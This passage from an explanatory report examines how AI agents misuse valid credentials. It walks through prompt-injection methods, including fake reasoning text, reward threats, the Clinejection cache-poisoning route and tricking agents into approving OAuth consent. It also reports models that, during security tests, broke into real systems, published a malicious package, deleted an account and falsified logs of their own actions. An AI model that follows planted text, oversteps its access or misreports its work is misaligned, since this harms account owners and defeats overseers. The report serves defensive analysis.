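Many of the available figures come from companies that sell security products. In one vendor's analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which Ganesan cites, 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% relied on API keys or similar long-lived tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Anyone can publish an open-source server, so the percentages may differ for the servers that companies use.

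Another vendor survey found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages in 2025, of which only 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted 23.8 million secrets in code that programmers added to public GitHub pages in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* interprets this conservatively, as evidence that people who build agents work in an environment with many exposed keys, but not that agents leaked them.

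Vendor surveys of managers are weaker evidence still, because they rely on what organisations report about themselves. In a survey by Gravitee, which sells API management software, 21.9% of organisations said they treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% said they ran them on shared API keys.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Among the cases where a developer had written a credential directly into a skill, 72% showed signs of AI-assisted programming. The study concludes that AI coding tools spread insecure habits. This may be right, but the 72% figure alone can't establish it, because AI may have helped write a similar share of the skills that leak nothing.

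The scale of credential exposure on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in early 2026, depends on what is counted. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned the site's posts and comments and found 572 strings formatted like API keys, from 101 agents, though some may have been invented or expired. In the site's own database, the security firm Wiz could access the tokens of about 1.5 million agents. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) explains that anyone with a valid token could act as that agent, including by editing or deleting its posts. But the agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, so the number of tokens greatly overstates the number of victims. Moltbook has since fixed the vulnerability.

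### What a service can verify at the end of a chain

Agents often divide a task among other agents, which adds steps between the owner and the service. The usual way to pass authority along is token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another. The standard for this, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the new token names only the user, and the service cannot tell that anyone else is involved. In delegation, the token names both the user and the party acting for them.

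Suppose the bakery's owner asks an assistant to pay this week's invoices, and everyone uses delegation.

1. The owner logs in to the bank and approves the assistant. The bank issues a token that names her as the user and the assistant as the party acting for her. It permits reading transactions and scheduling payments.
2. The assistant gives the flour invoice to a sub-agent, along with its token.
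3. The sub-agent sends that token to the bank's authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, with a second token proving its own identity. It receives a new token that names the owner as the user, the sub-agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier actor.
4. The sub-agent sends the bank a request to pay £800, with the new token attached.

The bank can verify that its own system issued the token, that the token has not expired and that it permits payments. It can also see that the sub-agent is acting for the owner. The token lists the assistant as an earlier actor, but under the standard earlier actors are "informational only", and the bank must not use them to decide whether to allow the payment.

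The bank cannot verify what the owner asked for or what the assistant told the sub-agent. A token that permits scheduling payments can be used to send £800 to the flour supplier or £8,000 to a stranger. An OAuth extension allows much more detailed permissions, so a token could in principle be limited to one payee and one amount. But then somebody has to approve each payment, which is the work the owner wanted to avoid.

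The bank also can't be sure that authority narrowed along the chain. If Kᵢ is the set of actions open to the i-th party, a safe chain needs Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ at every step, so that nobody can pass on a permission they lack. An assistant that can only read transactions should not be able to create a sub-agent that makes payments. The exchange standard doesn't enforce this rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a program may request and receive wider scopes than an earlier party in the chain had. An authorisation server can refuse such a request, but the standard leaves that policy to whoever runs the server. Comparing scopes is harder when the chain crosses companies, because they have no shared vocabulary for them.

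Even a chain that narrows permissions correctly can allow a harmful combination of actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email. Each action is acceptable alone, but together they let an agent send confidential files to an outsider, and the token cannot express a limit on combining them.

Withdrawing access is also less reliable than the owner might expect. Exchanging one token for another doesn't link the two, so revoking the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second. If the sub-agent gets a one-hour token at 11:55 and the owner disconnects the assistant at noon, the sub-agent may be able to make payments until 12:55. Withdrawal can also remove too much access when several people share an agent, since one person's withdrawal should not cut off the others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a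 research system that keeps a shared agent's access for as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains.

Engineers are working on better records of the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six formats for preserving and checking the path from one exchange to the next. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a more basic problem, the lack of a consistent way for tokens to show what kind of actor is involved. Both were still drafts in April 2026. That month, Otsuka and colleagues reported that no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised a particular action three or four steps down a chain.

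### A valid credential and the owner's intent

With a better record, the bank could see who passed authority to whom, but not whether the owner wanted the payment. Older security systems seldom had to separate the two, because the use of a valid credential within its scope was good evidence that its owner intended the action. A person who logged in had chosen what to do, and a program did what its programmer had written. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about OAuth and other identity systems, which assume predictable software and a single authenticated party.

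The use of a credential was never perfect evidence of its owner's intent. Thieves stole the SWIFT operators' credentials at Bangladesh Bank, and attackers altered a web page to deceive Bybit's signers. But these failures required a thief, a deceived owner, altered software or a programming error. An AI agent can use a credential for a purpose its owner never intended without any of these, even when she has sole control of the credential and the software is exactly what she installed.

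This can happen because an outsider planted instructions in something the agent reads, or because the agent chose a bad way to do what its owner asked. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) cites a news report of an assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from the gym's waiting list without the user's explicit approval.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that a valid credential is "necessary but not sufficient" for authentic action. They say current methods authenticate the "container", such as a token or certificate, but not the "content", which includes the model, its instructions and the intent behind its next step. If hidden text takes control of an agent halfway through a task, the agent's token is still correctly signed and its model is still the one its owner registered. Secure hardware can still prove that nobody has altered the agent's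 code, because the attacker changed only what the agent read.

The survey didn't test any agents, so it cannot show how often this happens, but its main argument is about what the checks cover and doesn't depend on frequency. Otsuka and colleagues go further, asking whether anyone could ever prove intent cryptographically and suggesting that technical methods may reach their limit there. Most services don't need that level of proof. If the owner has approved the payment of a specific amount to a specific account, and understood what she was approving, the bank doesn't have to know the agent's reasons. The gap remains for every decision she leaves to the agent's judgement, and delegating such decisions is usually the reason for having an agent.

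One proposal is to replace a valid-or-invalid check with a confidence score that would fall when an agent's behaviour departed from its declared purpose. This might catch an agent that misbehaves repeatedly. It would do less to stop a single false payment by an agent with a good record, since the money could be gone before the score changed.

The gap also makes logs harder to interpret. If the agent uses its owner's credential, a log entry showing that she paid £800 may look the same whether she made the payment, her agent made it as she wished, her agent made it against her wishes, or a thief made it with a copied token. Anyone investigating a disputed payment would also need the agent's records, including what it had read. The law does not yet settle who should bear the loss. According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents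 by April 2026.

### What is new, and what is not

Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. Otsuka and colleagues write that identity systems designed for people have "collapsed" because of agents, and want new ones designed from first principles. Tabata, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, thinks agents mostly need established OAuth practices, applied consistently. Programs worked in the background with their users' authority long before language models, and the only change may be that they now do so more often.

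Tabata is more convincing about how to issue, limit and check credentials. Shared keys, service accounts with too many permissions and tokens that nobody revokes are old mistakes. The National Bureau of Standards was already advising agencies in 1980 to give every user a unique identity. "Collapsed" is also too strong, since the survey itself finds that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well and reports that the payments company Block uses existing standards to identify its programs.

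But better credential management doesn't remove the main new difficulty, which is that the same process interprets untrusted text and has the authority to act. The bakery's old bookkeeping program also read invoices from strangers, and a false invoice could give it a wrong amount or account number. Its programmer had decided in advance what each part of an invoice could affect, so unless the program had a flaw, no wording could make it email out the customer list. With an agent, any sentence in the invoice may influence which tool it uses next.

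Biba's strict policy would forbid this arrangement, because the agent reads low-integrity text and then writes to high-integrity records. Clark and Wilson's model would allow it only through a procedure certified to handle any input safely. Nobody can yet certify that for a language model, which may respond differently even to the same input.

Human employees have always combined these roles. A clerk reads letters from strangers and has authority to make payments, and the Twitter hackers showed how well deception can work on such people. AI agents now have the same weakness and can act much faster than a clerk. Ganesan adds that coding agents start other programs whose behaviour the agents' own safeguards don't monitor. A company can also run thousands of copies of the same agent, so wording that misleads one of them may work on many others.

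Giving an account too many permissions becomes more dangerous when an AI agent uses the account. Previously, such an account usually caused harm only if someone stole its key, misused it or found a flaw in the program. An agent may use those permissions to cause harm simply because it read a misleading email.

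## How can an outsider make an agent misuse a valid credential?

An agent that misuses its permissions because of a misleading email is a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy used this name in 1988 for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and let users name the file for its output. As Hossen (2026) retells the case in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a user who had no right to change the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it by naming it as the output file.

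Both permissions were reasonable, since the compiler had to record bills and users had to choose where their output went. But the authority to write to the file came from one party and the choice of file from another, and nothing checked that the authority was meant for that use. The capabilities that Saltzer and Schroeder described solve this by combining the choice of file with the authority to write to it. If users must supply a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name, a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there.

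Websites have had the same problem. A malicious page can make a visitor's browser send a request to the visitor's bank, and the browser attaches the session string automatically. Banks usually prevent this by accepting only requests that come from their own forms. Hossen points out that this doesn't stop a misled AI agent, because the agent opens the bank's genuine form and fills it in.

### From an emailed invoice to a payment

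Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe how an agent could become a confused deputy while reading invoices. In the bakery, it would happen like this:

1. The owner asks her assistant to summarise the invoices in her mailbox.
2. The assistant opens a message from an outsider.
3. Text in the message asks for a payment.
4. The assistant passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the owner asked only for a summary.
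5. The sub-agent sends the payment order to the bank with a valid credential, and the bank pays.
6. The bank knows which program sent the order, but it cannot tell that the idea came from a stranger's email.

Every login check works correctly. The email provider recognises the assistant, and the bank finds that the sub-agent's token is genuine, unexpired and valid for payments.

The attack worked because the assistant acted on a stranger's text and had access to a credential that could make payments during a task that only required reading. Fixing the second fault would have been enough here, because the bank would have refused a payment from a sub-agent with a read-only token. It would not be enough if the owner had asked the assistant to pay this week's invoices. The assistant would then need permission to pay, and a stranger's text could still change the amount or the account number.

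The example is hypothetical, but it shows how agents differ from Hardy's compiler. The compiler did the same thing each time it received the same file name, while an agent's response depends on wording and partly on chance. The attacker's request also arrives inside a document that the agent has good reason to read. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model directly, much as the Instagram thieves wrote to Meta's assistant.

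### What attackers write

The crudest injections order the model to ignore its previous instructions. Attackers have many other methods, and the largest collection comes from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, which worked 4.3% of the time, was to insert text that looked like the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already decided to act. Telling the model to skip its safety checks worked 4.1% of the time, and offering rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time. One template described the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel and, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and against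 nine models.

Participants usually had to hide the attack as well. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains the attacker's text. A successful attack makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The change to the mailbox is tiny, but the user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect the assistant.

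Injected text can be more effective when it presents a harmful action as part of the agent's task than when it bluntly orders the action. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) compared the two approaches in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*. Mistral Large attempted an unauthorised action 2.7% of the time when given a blunt order, and 45.9% of the time when the text presented the action as necessary for the user's task. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, the rate rose from zero to 57.1%. But one Latin American model, tested in Spanish, became less likely to attempt the action.

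### The altered Cline release

In February 2026, someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline, an AI programming tool. The thief probably got the token through an AI agent.

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, based on Claude, to read and sort new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, explains how an outsider could get from that agent to the credentials for publishing Cline:

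1. Cline's software copied the title of each issue into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could write instructions there.
2. The agent could run commands on the computer it was using. A suitable title could persuade it to install a package that the attacker had prepared, and the package would run code that the model never saw.
3. The agent shared a cache, a store of files that saves time on later jobs, with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The attacker's code could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then leave altered files under the same names.
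4. The nightly job would load the altered files and run them. That job held the publishing tokens, which also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

The agent had no publishing token and could not change Cline's code. Its GitHub permissions were narrow, as the principle of least privilege recommends, but it could still affect a more powerful job indirectly through the cache. Under Biba's ban on reading down, a job that publishes software to the public should not load files that a job reading strangers' messages can change.

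Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried several times to reach the company, but it acted only after Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* says the developers removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing their credentials. They deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library from which programmers download the command-line version of Cline, and left the exposed one active. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

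At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline. Its only functional change was a script that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later. The attack did not affect Cline's code editor extensions, which have far more users. A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious. With the same token, the thief could have published a program that stole users' passwords.

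The agent's design, the mistake with the token and the altered release are well established, but how the thief got the token is less certain. Khan tested the first step of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, not the real one, and got Claude to run planted code every time. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in an unusual way that matches the traces of a tool Khan had released for tampering with caches. This suggests that someone altered the cache, but it isn't evidence that they got in through the issue-sorting agent.

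Khan writes only that the publisher "presumably" exploited the same flaw, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Cline's post-mortem attributes the incident to the flaw, but it describes what an attacker could have done and includes no record of the actual theft. The agent is still the most likely route, because the flaw was open for seven weeks and led to the token that the thief used. The case is strong evidence that such a route existed, but only circumstantial evidence that a criminal has used prompt injection to steal a publishing token.

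### Agents that press the approve button

An injected agent can also give an outsider lasting access. Under OAuth, an account's owner approves a program's access by clicking a button on a consent screen. Hossen tested whether an agent working in its user's logged-in browser would click that button because of text on another page.

The tests used websites that Hossen had built, with no real accounts. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to read a page about a billing project and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page described an access approval as holding up the work and linked to the consent screen. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and the note gave an outside web address for the service to send the account's billing events to.

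With no defence, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, none of 92 runs produced an unauthorised request, so the original note was the cause. The agents often reported the approval to the user as progress.

Hossen then instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 that text on web pages was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. The model still approved access in 7 of 10 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be from about 35% to 93%. The same instruction had cut the figure to 1 in 10 on an earlier version of the pages, whose addresses and code labelled the parties by role and marked the note as untrusted. Real attackers don't label their text, so tests with such labels can make a defence look much better than it is.

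A check by the service worked better. Before each run, Hossen gave the service a list of the approvals named in the user's task, and the service rejected everything else. The agents were just as easy to mislead and sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, but the service rejected it every time. It accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for the action.

The check can block legitimate requests. If the user asks for "any pending setup tasks" without giving an address, the service will reject a genuine address as well as a false one, and the user must repeat the request with the address included. The check also cannot protect users from the agent's advice. In 49 of the 53 blocked consent attacks, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step, and a user who trusted the report would then press the button themselves.

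The 73 out of 73 figure applies to a direct note in the main text of a page. When Hossen used a less direct note in small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 4 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.4 in none. In another test, the task named one account and the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five of its runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight of its runs.

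### What agent software checks by default

Most developers start building an agent with a framework, ready-made software that passes the model's requests to its tools. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe.

All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. By default, none of them checked whether the agent was authorised to make a particular request with particular values. They might check that a payment amount is a number, but not whether the bakery owes that amount to that account. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent then has a valid permission and a target that may have come from anyone.

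Developers can add the missing check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic presents the gap as a design choice rather than a security flaw in the products. Stripe's servers may also apply checks that its public code doesn't show. But a developer who assumes that the framework handles authorisation won't add the check.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the framework carried it out on a simulated payment system. Mellafe Zuvic's own control program, ScopeGate, blocked the identical request because the account wasn't on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that learned the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate requests in one set of tests.

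These results are good, but ScopeGate's own author designed the tests. An earlier version let through a payment whose amount was a special value meaning "not a number", which a simple comparison with the spending limit failed to catch. The list of approved accounts must also come from a source the model cannot influence, or an attacker could use the agent to add an account. Mellafe Zuvic sums up the limits as "containment is not cure", since the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

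How often an agent attempts an unauthorised action also depends on the model. In a separate comparison of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that the 12 cheaper ones attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 leading ones in 19%. Individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. These figures count attempts in a closed test environment, not successful thefts. But a company that runs thousands of agents has a financial reason to choose the cheaper models.

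### How often does injection succeed?

The newest models resist injection much better than those of a year ago, at least in their developers' tests. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat covers Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and The Decoder covers those for the later Opus 5.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
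|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition, per attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
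| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were given different tests, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was worse. The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6% depending on the task and the number of attempts, and additional safeguards reduced the higher figure to 57.1%. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test, where the success rate fell by more than half.

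A result of 0% does not mean the true rate is zero. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, a true rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Attackers also look for unusual situations, so a developer's sample may miss the ones they would exploit.

The competition's figures could overstate or understate the real risk. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's answer also concealed it, and a thief who needs only one payment may not care whether the owner finds out afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action, concealed or not, about 1 to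 3% of the time.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 seldom failed in OpenAI's tests when attackers wrote to it directly, but injections through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An agent that handles the bakery's mail mostly faces injections through outside content.

### How small rates add up

Repeated attempts help an attacker, by the same arithmetic that helped a help desk notice false requests. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is again 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. For n attempts, each with chance p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

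| Chance per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% | 14% | 87% | Over 99% |

Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can make 200 attempts unless someone notices and blocks them. Reducing the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% helps a great deal against 200 attempts but much less against several thousand.

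However, attempts are rarely independent, and the formula overstates the danger when some targets resist every attack and others are easy. The first attempt against Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded 86% of the time within ten tries and almost always within 200. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because some test cases were much harder than others. In an extreme case, one agent in a hundred might be vulnerable to every attack and the other 99 to none. The average success rate would be 1%, but 200 attempts against one agent chosen at random would also have a 1% chance of success.

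The formula understates the danger when attackers learn from earlier attempts. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Ordinary misleading emails made it send a message in 0.67% of cases. The researchers then used a second AI model to write the emails and adapt them to the assistant's responses, with up to 45 attempts for each of 150 scenarios. This AI attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, whereas independent attempts at the original rate would have succeeded in about 26%.

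Most of that difference came from better writing, since the attacker's first email already worked 61.4% of the time. The attacker also had the assistant's full instructions, which an outsider might not have. But the emails worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro, so an attacker can practise on one model and use the resulting emails on another.

When thousands of businesses use the same model, they may share its weaknesses, so attacks on them may not succeed or fail independently. If 10,000 bakeries each receive one malicious email and the success rate is 1%, an average of 100 will lose money whether or not the attempts are independent. If the attempts are independent, the number will nearly always be close to 100. If the bakeries share a weakness, most emails might fail everywhere until someone finds wording that works on almost every bakery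 at once. A bank could absorb steady losses as a routine cost but might not be ready for so many at the same time.

### Can anyone eliminate prompt injection?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian offer a possible reason. They think most defences wrongly assume that a model can be safe if it separates instructions from data. A useful agent often has to act on what it reads. If a department head approves a travel refund by email, the agent should take the approval into account, which it can't do if it ignores everything in emails.

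Suppose the flour supplier's usual address sends the bakery's agent a message with a new account number. The message adds that the owner approved the change by phone that morning. There are two possibilities:

- The message is true, and the agent should pay the new account.
- A thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox and invented the phone call, and the agent should not pay.

The agent receives exactly the same text in both cases and cannot check the claim, so it must pay with the same probability, q, in both. The thief then succeeds with probability q, and the agent blocks the genuine change with probability 1 − q. These two error rates always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. A more intelligent model would face the same tradeoff, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases.

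Experiments show that current defences handle false claims of authority badly. Researchers wrote pairs of emails that were identical except for one clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to act. Two of Meta's programs for detecting injections did little better than guessing which was which, and one did slightly worse. A version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injection sent unauthorised replies to 88% of the emails with false claims, compared with 54% for the original model. The AI attacker most often forged an earlier message from the user, which the assistant then accepted as a real instruction.

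The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof does not show that such indistinguishable pairs always exist, because this depends on what an agent can verify. They also write that defences are not futile. The proof does not estimate how often the problem will arise, so it is compatible with the low rates Anthropic reports for Opus 5.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as prompt injection. The term usually means that a model follows planted text as if it were an instruction. An agent that believes a false claim about a phone call makes a different mistake, one a human clerk could easily make too. Models could learn to ignore almost all hidden commands and still believe a well-written lie. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call both mistakes prompt injection, which makes the problem look harder to eliminate but gives a better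 idea of what attackers will try next.

The best reply is that the model doesn't have to make the final decision. Surapani and colleagues treat a model's request as one input to an authorisation decision, which separate software makes by fixed rules. They accept that training can make models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but it only changes probabilities, whereas a rule outside the model applies however persuasive the email was. If the bank refuses any payment to a new account until someone has phoned the supplier on a number already on file, the two cases can be told apart. Companies have long used this kind of check to protect their clerks from forged letters.

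This reply is convincing for payments and access approvals, where a business can list in advance what it will accept. It doesn't refute the proof, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves recommend that a separate layer of software verify claims. Fixed rules can also reject legitimate requests, as the proof implies. Hossen's check rejected every address the user had not named, so it would have rejected a genuine one too.

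The reply is weaker when nobody can write the list. The bakery's owner might ask her agent to handle customers' complaints sensibly and give refunds where they seem fair. A rule can limit each refund to £20, but it cannot determine whether a customer's cake arrived crushed. Some people will lie, so unless the owner checks each claim herself, the agent must decide which strangers to believe.

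## Can an agent misuse credentials when nobody is attacking it?

An agent can also misuse credentials when no attacker has written anything to mislead it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems while working on cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked the models to attack those organisations. In most cases, the models used passwords and tokens they had found to get in or to get further.

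### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It found a fourth in August and published a fuller assessment in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

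The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, whose target was a fictional company. During the exercise, the model found credentials that connected it to the real internet. It also found a document showing that someone at the company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that package's name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so Mythos 5 opened an account there and published a malicious package under the name. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that test new packages. One of them leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to get into the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

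An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model assumed neighbouring machines were targets set up for other contestants, and it used access tokens and passwords to get into one of them. It then downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by mistake. It tried eight times in all to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It found a password in a file on an outside organisation's machine, used the password to become an administrator, collected more credentials and changed the settings to make the system easier to access.

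Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After failing, it came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. Anthropic does not explain in its assessment how the model got in, so the role of credentials is unknown.

Anthropic now attributes the models' attacks on real systems to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. In July, it thought the models had mistaken those systems for part of the simulation, but by September it considered what the models had written about their own beliefs too little evidence for that claim. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

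The best evidence of bias comes from comparing Mythos 5's judgments during the incident with those of fresh copies of the same model. Anthropic showed the copies the results Mythos 5 had received from its tools, one at a time, and they judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. Mythos 5 had clearly recognised this only about 1% of the time.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

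The largest case began in July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. The instructions ruled out any other method, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. For many of the programs, agents could not solve the task using the specified flaw. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

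On 10 July, one agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed in public, and posted them for the other agents. METR mentions two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. The agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to obtain the company's own credentials, which gave them much wider access. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets on its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used stolen signing material to forge a token and download a private file from a user's account, much as Storm-0558 had forged tokens to read Microsoft customers' mail.

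Most of this harmed confidentiality, but the agents also altered code, software and records. One changed a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed another change with a misleading description, though nobody merged the proposal. Inside OpenAI's network, agents replaced a trusted software image with one they had made. OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran it. METR also found that about 7% of the agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors rely on.

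The two investigations differ on motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn this, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The exact split is uncertain because an AI model sorted the agents and METR had no time to check the results carefully. OpenAI had not switched on the check that worried the agents, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had already worked out how to produce.

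METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it acts, that the attack was outside their task. This contradicts the earlier July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data because that would be social engineering, even though the agents were already using stolen credentials. METR found no agent that tried to alert a person.

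METR's account also has limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR's staff had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. Still, METR is more independent than a company assessing its own models. It has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

### How often do models overstep?

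Both companies had switched off safeguards for these tests and told the models to hack something. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But some of its models have also overstepped their limits in tests and training where nobody asked them to break into anything.

Anthropic mentions that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. It gives no rate for this, but its September assessment includes several measurements of related behaviour:

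| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a severely harmful action in a broken capture-the-flag exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to leave its permitted environment during coding and data work | 59% | 15% | 0% |

The first test counts faking an identity and planting malicious software as well as breaking into systems, so neither row shows how often models misuse credentials they find. An AI model ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the figures. In the first test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

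Anthropic found some closer parallels in Mythos 5's training tasks on imitation websites. When flaws in a task made the intended solution unavailable, the model sometimes guessed passwords or reset the passwords of other accounts. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, or one in 4,000, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts like these as harmless because they took place in a simulation. But training involves a very large number of episodes, and an agent that learns this excuse may use it where the accounts are real.

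### Are these integrity attacks?

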